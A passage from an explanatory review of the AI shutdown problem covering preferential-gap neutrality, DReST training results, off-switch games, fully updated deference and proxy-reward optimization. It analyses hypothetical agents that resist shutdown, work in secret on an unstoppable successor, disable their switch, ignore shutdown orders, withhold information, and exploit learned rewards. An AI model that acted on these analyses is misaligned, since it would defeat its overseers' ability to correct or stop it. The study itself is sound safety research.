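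Thornley adds two more assumptions to get from neutrality to safe behaviour. First, the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, and it picks at random among the rest. Second, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at some. An agent that meets all these conditions never resists shutdown.

### Which assumptions are exact

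The gap tolerates any error in how the agent compares short lives with long ones, and the agent's loss from resisting shutdown can be any amount above zero, but other assumptions must hold exactly.

One assumption is that the robot gives every length a positive probability. If it rounds its one-in-a-million chance down to zero, its two options no longer have the same set of possible lengths, so it has no preference between them and disconnects the button at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never assigns zero probability to a length, because no later evidence could correct it. This argument is good for ideal reasoners, but a neural network may well treat 0.000001 and zero alike.

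The definition of preference is also exact, because an agent prefers an option only if it chooses that option every time. A network that samples its actions usually gives each available action some probability, so by this definition it has no preferences. Extending Thornley's theorem to an agent that picks the better option 99 percent of the time would require a bound on the error that each step of the proof adds, which the theorem doesn't include.

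Resisting shutdown must also leave the agent worse off at every length of life. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips makes 1 in a short life and 3 in a long one if it allows shutdown. If it resists, it makes 0 in a short life but 10 in a long one, because successful resistance is evidence that it is powerful. Neutrality then doesn't determine whether the agent resists.

Thornley extends neutrality to such cases with a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent adds up the value a plan would have at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is, and picks the plan with the highest total. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. In the paperclip case, the totals are 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so the agent resists. Thornley expects it to make only a token effort, because surviving with little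 effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In a version of the case with this option, token resistance raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10 to 10.01 percent.

Neutrality+ requires the agent to follow the standard axioms of expected utility within each length, along with transitivity and a weak independence condition. Designers also have to set an exchange rate between the utility scales for different lengths by training the agent to be exactly indifferent between certain pairs of lotteries. Unlike at a knife edge, an error here does little harm. If resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at every length, the agent will prefer not to resist under any positive exchange rate.

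### What a nearly neutral agent will pay

Suppose the robot is neutral except that it gives a small weight w to the true effect of its actions on its survival. Disconnecting the button removes a 20 percent chance of losing future rewards worth 9, a gain of 1.8. If disconnecting costs c, the robot does it when

$$1.8\,w > c$$

With w = 0.01, the agent gives up at most 0.018 of a day's reward to resist shutdown, or about 26 minutes of work for a robot that works around the clock. With w = 0.1, it gives up at most about four hours and 20 minutes. Halving w halves this amount, so in this model neutrality is approximation-robust as long as resisting means giving up a real amount of reward.

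The amount the robot would give up also rises with what it stands to lose. If its future were worth 9,000, a weight of 0.01 would be enough for it to give up 18 days of work. A nearly complete gap may therefore protect people from a modest agent but not from a very capable one with large plans.

Even a perfectly neutral agent may pay in advance to resist shutdown. Thornley describes a money-making agent awaiting a coin toss. After heads, it will earn $2 in total. After tails, it will earn $5 if it survives to the last step, but it will probably shut down before then with $2. It can build a robot now that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails. The robot increases the share of long lives that follow tails, which raises the average value of a long life from $2.50 to $3.33, while short lives are still worth $2. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and weights both lengths equally would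 pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. Thornley points out that the agent turns the robot down at a price of $1, and that designers can make such commitments expensive.

### The DReST reward

Ordinary training has no reason to produce an agent that chooses its trajectory length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, supply one with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same short game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and a length pays less the more often the agent has already chosen it. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, the reward is

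$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent picks the long one ten times in a row. In round 11, the reward formula multiplies its coins by 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if it picks the long one again, and by 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69 if it switches. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't know which round it is in, so it does best by randomizing. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as many coins as possible at each.

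They tested this in small grids, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays the end of the game. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of game length. With two possible lengths, the entropy is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main grid, agents with a conventional reward scored 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness, while DReST agents scored 0.99 and 0.90.

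Entropy hardly changes near its maximum, so a score of 0.99 is compatible with a split of about 54 to 46. Such an imbalance may not matter. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with a moderately biased choice of lengths still wouldn't spend resources to influence shutdown. Someone who lets a biased coin decide between two options would be foolish to spend resources on biasing it further, because they could just pick the option they wanted.

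The training method also tolerates errors in m, which designers of more capable agents could only estimate. Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and made one length worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the other. The entropy of the agent's choice between lengths stayed above 0.5 for ratios between a tenth and ten, so the agent still chose the rarer length at least 11 percent of the time. Once an agent has chosen one length 22 more times than the other, the discount of 0.9²², or about a tenth, cancels a tenfold difference in reward.

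### Neural networks and language models

The agents in that study used a lookup table and were tested on the same grid they trained on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones.

| | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
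| PPO, conventional reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, conventional reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were also better at collecting coins, perhaps because randomness kept them from memorizing the training grids. Their neutrality was well below 1. With two lengths, an entropy of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave them 100 prompts in which they could raise their expected reward by influencing a human overseer. Versions trained with a conventional reward did so 91 percent of the time, and versions trained with DReST 47 percent.

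The team then trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about everyday tasks. Each prompt offered a good and a bad version of both a short and a long trajectory. One test used 500 new prompts of this kind. Another used 500 prompts in which the model could make a longer trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. A neutral model would never do this because of the lower scores, even though it always raised the expected score.

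| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of choosing the long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, both models came very close to POST but remained far from neutral. At least one assumption linking POST to neutrality must therefore fail, most likely the assumption that an agent without a preference won't sacrifice anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Thornley expects competent agents to meet that condition, but these models are small and may not be competent enough.

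The mean probability of paying is the relevant figure if the model samples its answers, as most chatbots do. At 0.30, Qwen would have a 97 percent chance of paying at least once in ten independent choices. The last row describes a model that always gives its most likely answer. Run that way, Qwen would pay on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, and Llama on none. Qwen's two results come from the same network, so how people run a model can matter as much as how they trained it. Lowering the sampling temperature would also help, since halving it from the normal setting would reduce a 0.30 probability of paying to about 0.16.

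These averages don't show how the probability of influencing shutdown depends on the score lost by doing so, which a bound for nearly neutral agents would need. Three sets of control prompts help a little. When influencing shutdown left the score unchanged, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Neutrality gives no protection when resistance requires no sacrifice, so this proposal, like utility indifference, needs resistance to require one. When influencing shutdown improved the score at each length, Qwen favoured it. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned a general aversion to influencing shutdown. That would be safe in these tests, but it isn't neutrality, and Thornley doubts that designers can train this kind of aversion reliably.

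### Very unlikely survival

A neutral agent gives weight to every possible length of time before shutdown, however improbable. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* objected that this makes the agent's behaviour depend on strange hypotheticals, such as what would happen if people watched an AI do something outrageous and left it running.

The commenter imagined an agent that wants paperclips and is building a successor with no shutdown button. Even in futures where nobody shuts the agent down before the successor is finished, the agent does better by working in secret, because people who know about the project can still fight the successor. Neutrality therefore doesn't rule out secrecy, although secrecy also prevents people from shutting the agent down in time.

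Thornley called this a nice point that needed more thought, and replied that acting openly has an advantage too. If the agent works openly and people let it continue, they are probably willing to cooperate, which helps its plans. The 2025 paper adds that a neutral agent will choose the cheapest method even if that makes shutdown almost certain. Suppose the agent can build a robot covertly, with a 1 percent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly, with a 99 percent chance but at a slightly lower cost. It will build the robot openly. But this example assumes that the robot is equally useful whether or not people know about it, and the commenter had objected that it might not be.

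Unlikely lengths are also the hardest to plan for. If the robot needs 400 simulated futures of a given length to judge a plan, a length that comes up once in a million takes 400 million simulations. It could simulate that length directly, but it would probably have little experience to base the simulation on. An ordinary maximizer is hardly affected because, unlike an agent that satisfies Neutrality+, it multiplies any mistake about such a future by one in a million.

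The problem is most obvious after a shutdown command. Suppose operators order the robot to stop at midnight, and the order has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The robot doesn't resist, but it still gives as much weight to running past midnight as it did before the order. It may spend the evening repairing a conveyor belt for its own use the next day, much as Holtman's factory agent improved a petrol assembly line that it would never use. Thornley notes that designers can choose how much weight each length gets. But they have to choose in advance, and the weights don't change when the order comes.

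### The cost in performance

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that the authorities will either jail him or they won't, and that he is better off keeping the money in both cases. He therefore doesn't pay, overlooking that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had already described a case of this kind. A money-making agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99 percent chance of reaching that step if it works and a 1 percent chance if it steals. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent reaches the next step, so a neutral agent steals. Its expected earnings are then $3, compared with $100 if it works.

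In Thorstad's example, an agent in a grid can press a button to get more time and collect a second coin. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, however valuable that coin is, so the loss in coin value has no upper limit. But the proportional loss is limited, since the agent still collects at least half as much on average as one that always presses. It might do worse in deployment, because a neutral agent never presses the button if pressing takes time it could spend collecting coins and the game's end time is uncertain. Thornley and colleagues found that the "shutdownability tax" was small, but they measured how quickly agents learn to collect coins given the game length the agents chose, which leaves out the loss Thorstad describes.

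An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ keeps some of its usefulness. It will give up $1 now for $3 later, because investing has the higher total across the two trajectory lengths. It will also wait for a gap in traffic, because a collision is not a shutdown and doesn't change the length of its trajectory in Thornley's sense.

Thornley's papers predate Thorstad's but contain several replies to it. One is that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, but a neutral agent lets them shut it down afterwards and retrain it. If the retrained agent no longer values stealing, it does better by working however long it runs before shutdown, so it works. This reply is weaker where one reckless act does lasting harm.

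*The Shutdown Problem* also replies that some recklessness is unavoidable. Suppose the agent expects a shutdown and can either keep earning $2 or earn only $1 while it disables the button. The payoffs and probabilities can be the same as in the choice between stealing and working. An agent that cares only about how much money it makes at each step must treat the two choices alike, so if it works when it could steal, it also disables the button.

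The only solution is an agent that cares about the act of disabling the button, or about the wishes of the person who wants to press it. Thornley doubts that designers can instil such concerns reliably enough to depend on them. Thorstad thinks that agents will often respect an emphatic request to shut down, and that the usual arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance rest on assumptions nobody has yet defended. If Thorstad is right, designers who train for neutrality give up performance to prevent catastrophic resistance that was already unlikely.

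## Guarantees from the agent's uncertainty about what people want

Thorstad expects agents to respect an emphatic shutdown request because the request changes their beliefs. Someone who orders a shutdown gives credible evidence that continuing could end very badly, especially if they can say how strongly they feel about it. An agent that cares about human preferences then has its own reason to obey. The agent only needs some doubt about whether it has understood what people want, not a reward for shutting down or a preferential gap.

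In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a theorem. Their game has one human and one robot. The robot's only goal is to serve the human's utility, which only the human knows. The robot is considering one action, worth U to the human. Like Nayebi's assistant, it can act at once (yielding U), switch itself off (yielding 0), or defer by waiting for approval.

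A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. If the robot acts instead, it loses the chance to have a harmful action vetoed. If it switches itself off, it loses the benefit of a good action. The margin in favor of deferring is the smaller of these two expected losses:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0],\;\; P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0]\,\}$$

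Neither loss can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both losses are positive and deferring is strictly best. For the same reason, free information never hurts a decision-maker.

The human's choice has to depend on U for this to work. If the switch went off at random, deferring would yield a mixture of the other two options and could never beat the better of them.

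### How the margin shrinks as the robot learns

Suppose the warehouse robot can either restart a jammed conveyor belt or defer to its supervisor. It estimates that restarting the belt is worth +1 to the supervisor with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Restarting has an expected value of 0.8, and deferring to a supervisor who never errs has one of 0.9, so deferring is better by a margin of 0.1.

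Now let the supervisor make the wrong choice with probability ε. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) likewise reduces the game to two probabilities, that the human acts rationally and that the action is better than switching off.) Deferring is then worth 0.9(1 − ε) − 0.1ε = 0.9 − ε, so the robot defers as long as ε is below 10 percent. If its confidence in the action is p, deferring is worth p − ε and acting is worth 2p − 1. For any p of at least one half, the robot therefore prefers to defer when

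$$\varepsilon < 1 - p$$

In other words, it defers when the supervisor is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Margin | Supervisor's error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (a tie) | any error at all |

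A margin guarantee thus turns into a tie guarantee as the robot learns. With a planning error e of 0.001, the chance that the robot fails to defer to a perfect supervisor is at most e/D. This bound is 1 percent at a confidence of 0.9, 10 percent at 0.99, and 100 percent at 0.999, where it no longer guarantees anything.

The margin can disappear quickly as the robot gathers evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 90 percent reliable, raise a robot's confidence from 50 percent to 99.86 percent if they all agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, in which case the margin shrinks much faster than the uncertainty. With an expected value of 1 and a perfect human, the margin is 0.083 when the standard deviation is 1, 0.0042 when it is 0.5, and 0.0000018 when it is 0.25.

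As a robot grows more confident, it stops deferring later if a mistake would do more harm. If a bad restart does 10 units of harm instead of 1, a robot that is 99 percent confident that the restart is good still defers to a supervisor who errs up to about 9 percent of the time.

A robot can also be certain because of how its designers built it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave a robot 30 noisy comparisons between options. A robot that kept only the best-fitting utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, one of them with a fairly crude approximation, deferred in some cases and made similar decisions. In this model, a robot needs some estimate of its uncertainty in order to defer, but the estimate can be rough.

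### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on the fact that a robot can reduce its uncertainty by watching people. Suppose an AI has narrowed the human goal to two equally likely candidates when its programmers reach for the shutdown button. It could score 10 by pursuing the right one, but no plan does well on both, so a guess or a compromise averages 5. After a shutdown, the programmers would pursue the true goal themselves, less capably, and score 6.

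Shutting down is better than guessing. But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then score 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Arbital considers giving the AI uncertainty about its goal that it can't resolve by observation. But the reason for deferring to people is that their behaviour depends on the true goal, which also makes their behaviour evidence about that goal. If no evidence could settle the question, the AI would maximize the average of the candidate goals, just as if that average were a known goal.

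Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a limitation of their model, which is that the human at the switch is the only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the conveyor belt example, suppose the robot can disable its switch and run a free test that is wrong with a small probability t. This is worth 0.9 − t, compared with 0.9 − ε for deferring. The robot therefore defers only if the supervisor is more accurate than the test, and if both are perfect, it is indifferent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of such alternatives as a third condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a human whom the agent considers rational enough.

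Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about the objection. Russell replied that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, and that unless the AI is certain people would allow its plan, it does best to announce the plan and give them a chance to veto it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that because the AI can foresee that point, it will protect itself in advance.

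Russell's reply is correct if the programmers are rational and the AI's candidate goals include the true one. Programmers who knew that the AI would go on to score 10 wouldn't shut it down to get 6. If they did press the button, continuing must be worse than the AI thought, and it would do better to obey. But an AI that is sure that its candidates include the true goal can take the press for a mistake, and will then resist. The objection therefore depends on human error or on a wrong model of human goals, and a wrong model is one of the main reasons for having a shutdown button.

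Astral Codex Ten identifies the main disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell thought this would take an absurd starting point, such as certainty that people want the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colours. He added that if the AI's final goal were only 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. Yudkowsky expected every learning rule anyone can currently write down to end up far from human values. He thought an AI with a perfect rule would be safe but still wouldn't let people edit the rule, so leaving out a single line of code would be a permanent mistake.

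### Human error

A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to explain why a robot shouldn't always defer. They then study a "noisily rational" human, who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the margin for deferring is

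$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because the human overrules it more often when it is wrong. This gain falls as σ shrinks, and if Δ drops below zero, the robot stops deferring. It then acts without permission if it expects the action to be good and switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad.

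Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. From the values in their proof, it follows that the robot prefers acting to deferring when

$$P(U>0)\cdot P(\text{wrong veto})\cdot \text{average gain} \;>\; P(U<0)\cdot P(\text{correct veto})\cdot \text{average harm}$$

The left side is the good that mistaken vetoes would prevent, and the right side is the harm that correct vetoes would prevent. (The corollary printed in the paper drops a term, and would imply that the robot never prefers to act.)

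The two kinds of mistake therefore have very different effects. Suppose the supervisor catches every harmful restart of the conveyor belt but also vetoes 12 percent of the good ones. For a robot with a confidence of 0.9, the left side is 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108 and the right side is 0.1, so the supervisor's excessive caution leads the robot to go ahead without asking. A supervisor who approves everything makes both sides zero, which leaves the robot indifferent between asking and acting.

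The robot's behaviour changes suddenly at the threshold, but the value changes gradually. If the supervisor is wrong 12 percent of the time in both directions, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring 0.78, so acting without permission gains 0.02. If the robot believes the error rate is 12 percent but it is really 2 percent, acting without permission loses 0.08 compared with deferring.

A less sophisticated learner can avoid this last problem. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and infers the person's goal from them. One version uses maximum likelihood, adopting the goal that makes the orders it has heard most probable. If this robot misjudges a noisily rational person's error rate, its estimate of the goal is scaled up or down, but its choices stay the same. The ideal Bayesian robot, which also weighs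 its prior beliefs, performs best when its assumptions are right, but it may choose differently when it misjudges the error rate.

### Errors in the robot's model of the goal

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot the wrong list of features that the person might care about. If the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. If the list left out features that mattered, the robot mistook some sensible orders for errors, obeyed too little, and could do worse than the robot that followed every order. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

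The sign error in Carey's game has a more drastic effect. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. The sign error turns the −50 into +54 in the faulty robot's reward function. The robot is as uncertain as before about which case it is in, and it assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99 percent of the time. But since it expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, it takes that action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down.

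A robot that is uncertain about its goal defers only if it assigns some probability to its action being harmful. The sign error reduces both that probability and the margin Δ to zero, so the slightest doubt about the person's judgment favors acting. The failure is sudden, and the loss is much larger than for a robot that only underestimates the risk. Suppose such a robot puts the chance of a harmful restart at 1 percent when it is actually 10 percent, and its supervisor errs 5 percent of the time. It acts for a value of 0.8, when deferring would have yielded 0.85.

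Milli and colleagues proposed a way for the robot to check whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own assessment of them, and tests whether each one is rational under its model. If too many orders look irrational, it always obeys from then on. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

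Carey points out that the check has to rely on the same model. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under one name. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial period and then carries out the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot passes the check and never shuts down again.

Carey therefore wants a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the designers got the system's goals, prior beliefs or list of actions wrong. The small incentive would be a margin that doesn't shrink as the robot becomes more confident.

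### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The original theorem assumes that the robot plays once and that asking is free. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results need free feedback. If each question takes up supervisor time worth 0.02, the conveyor belt robot still asks at a confidence of 0.9, where asking gains 0.1, but not at 0.99, where asking gains 0.01. The robot asks less as it learns. Benavoli and colleagues prove that once the robot is certain, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, if sending messages reduces the payoff at all. In these models, acting without asking counts as disabling the switch, although a real robot that didn't ask might still stop when someone told it to.

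Repeating the game can also give the robot a reason to disobey a shutdown order. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible tasks, each with a fixed value per round that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The robot proposes the first task, and the supervisor orders it to shut down. In a one-round game, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it can instead do nothing and propose the second task in the next round. Staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. The robot therefore drops the rejected task but ignores the shutdown order.

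A third answer, "wait", fixes this. It tells the robot to stay on without doing the proposed task. A rational supervisor says "wait" if the other task is worth doing, and orders a shutdown only if neither task is. A robot that trusts the supervisor therefore has nothing to gain by staying on after a shutdown order.

The repair only makes shutting down as good as staying on, with no margin in its favor. If there is a probability q that the supervisor meant to say "wait", staying on to ask about the second task is worth 99q minus the penalty for asking. With no penalty, any doubt about the order is enough to keep the robot running. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot ignores the shutdown order whenever it thinks q is above about 0.5 percent. This threshold falls as the game gets longer.

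Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, design the rewards to handle repetition and cost. In every round, an AI either acts on its own or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct the AI only if the AI asks and the human is overseeing. Overman and Bayati assume that asking is burdensome, and that whenever either player changes strategy, the change in that player's value equals the change in one shared quantity. Under these assumptions, if the AI gains by acting on its own in some situation instead of asking, the human can't lose by it. The result should weaken gradually if the equality is only approximate. If the AI's gain differed from the change in the shared quantity by at most κ, the same reasoning would limit the human's loss to κ.

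They tested the approach on tasks in which an AI uses software tools and vague instructions create risks, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models, one playing the AI and the other the human, learned to ask and to oversee mostly at the risky steps, and safety violations fell. This is evidence that trained models can learn when to defer, but only when the designers have already included a penalty for violations in the reward.

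### Private information

Even a perfectly rational human can make a bad decision if the robot knows something that the human doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

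| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The user does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. Part of the gain comes because the user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

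Always deferring is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, or if it can tell the user everything it has seen. Otherwise, giving the user more information can make the optimal assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the user sees only the first digit, the optimal assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. When the user sees the full version number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant has to run one of the two types of code without asking.

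Better communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary takes it from always asking to almost never asking. Better communication never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, so the assistant in these examples overrides people for their own benefit. But if people ignore what the assistant's decision to ask reveals, giving them more information can lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep them less informed.

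### Deferring only when uncertain

In most of these cases, the robot stops deferring because it expects to do better for people by acting, and defenders of the approach see this as an advantage. A robot that is 99.9 percent sure where each parcel goes but asks about every one would interrupt its supervisor 1,000 times to prevent one mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with correct beliefs never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. A car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is driving too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

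Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain about what people want than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less valuable to people, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence exactly. They concluded that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct and an underconfident one would be ineffective.

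The defence therefore requires calibration, meaning that when a robot is 99.9 percent sure, it is right 99.9 percent of the time. If the parcel robot is that sure but right only 90 percent of the time, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 parcels instead of one. A supervisor who errs 2 percent of the time would make only 20, but the robot doesn't ask because it believes it is more accurate than the supervisor. The robot can't detect the problem from its own estimates, so someone has to compare its confidence with its record.

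*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids part of this dependence by having the person send the shutdown command as a separate message alongside their preferences about the task. The paper requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task. A shutdown command then expresses a separate preference, so the robot's confidence about the task gives it no reason to discount the command. The robot still has to represent the shutdown preference correctly, and a sign error there would be as damaging as the one in Carey's game.

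## Guarantees when the reward is only nearly right

A robot that tracks its uncertainty can ask its supervisor about doubtful cases. Many trained systems instead maximize a learned proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Designers usually judge a proxy by its average error on test examples, but a proxy with a small average error can still lead a strong optimizer to a terrible policy. The optimizer takes whichever action scores highest, and an action may score highest because the proxy is wrong about it.

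### One overrated action in a thousand

Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,000 ways to clear a backlog of parcels. The learned reward matches the true reward for 999 of them, whose values run in even steps from 0.001 to 0.999. The remaining way, pushing the parcels down a disused lift shaft, is worth −10, but its learned reward is 2, perhaps because it leaves the floor tidy. The average error over all 1,000 actions is 12/1,000, or 0.012. A perfect optimizer of the learned reward chooses the lift shaft, and its regret is about 11.

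The harm from the error depends on how hard the robot optimizes. The table shows the results for a robot that chooses at random among its highest-scoring actions.

| Actions the robot chooses among | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Top 500 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Top 100 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Top 10 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Top 1 | 2.00 | −10.00 |

The learned reward improves with each row down the table, but the true value improves only until the robot is choosing among roughly its top 150 actions, and then collapses. Operators who watched only the learned reward would miss the collapse.

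Lower training error helps only if the training examples include the lift shaft often enough. If the average error is ε and an action makes up a share p of the examples, the error on that action can be as large as ε/p. Every error has to stay below 0.05 to protect a margin of 0.1. Guaranteeing this for 1,000 equally common actions requires an average error below 0.00005, and guaranteeing it for an action that makes up one example in a million requires an average error below 0.00000005.

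If every action has some chance of appearing in the training data, a small enough average error in the reward guarantees a good choice. This guarantee is approximation-robust in form, but it is vacuous for a language model because even short answers have so many possible wordings that most have practically no chance of appearing in the data.

Language models do find outputs that a learned reward overrates. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which researchers trained a GPT model against a learned measure of human preference. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually high, so the model learned to steer towards a wedding party whatever the prompt. In a more recent case, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the learned reward overrated responses containing apologies, and the language model exploited this so persistently that its training collapsed.

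### Attributes the designers leave out

A proxy can also be wrong because it omits something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can trade a little of it for a little more of something the proxy counts. So if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

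Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

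Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. If it shifts resources evenly, it goes through these stages:

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute typically satisfy the second condition. The result holds for any optimization method, as long as the robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can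 go.

Even an omitted attribute that matters little can cause a large loss. Suppose the warehouse operators value *a* units of extra throughput at ln(1 + *a*), and value the wear each unit causes to the building at −0.001. A proxy that ignores wear looks nearly right, but it always favors more throughput. The true value peaks at 5.9 at 999 units, then falls to −0.8 at 9,999 units and −88 at 99,999. Giving wear a smaller weight would delay the loss but not prevent it.

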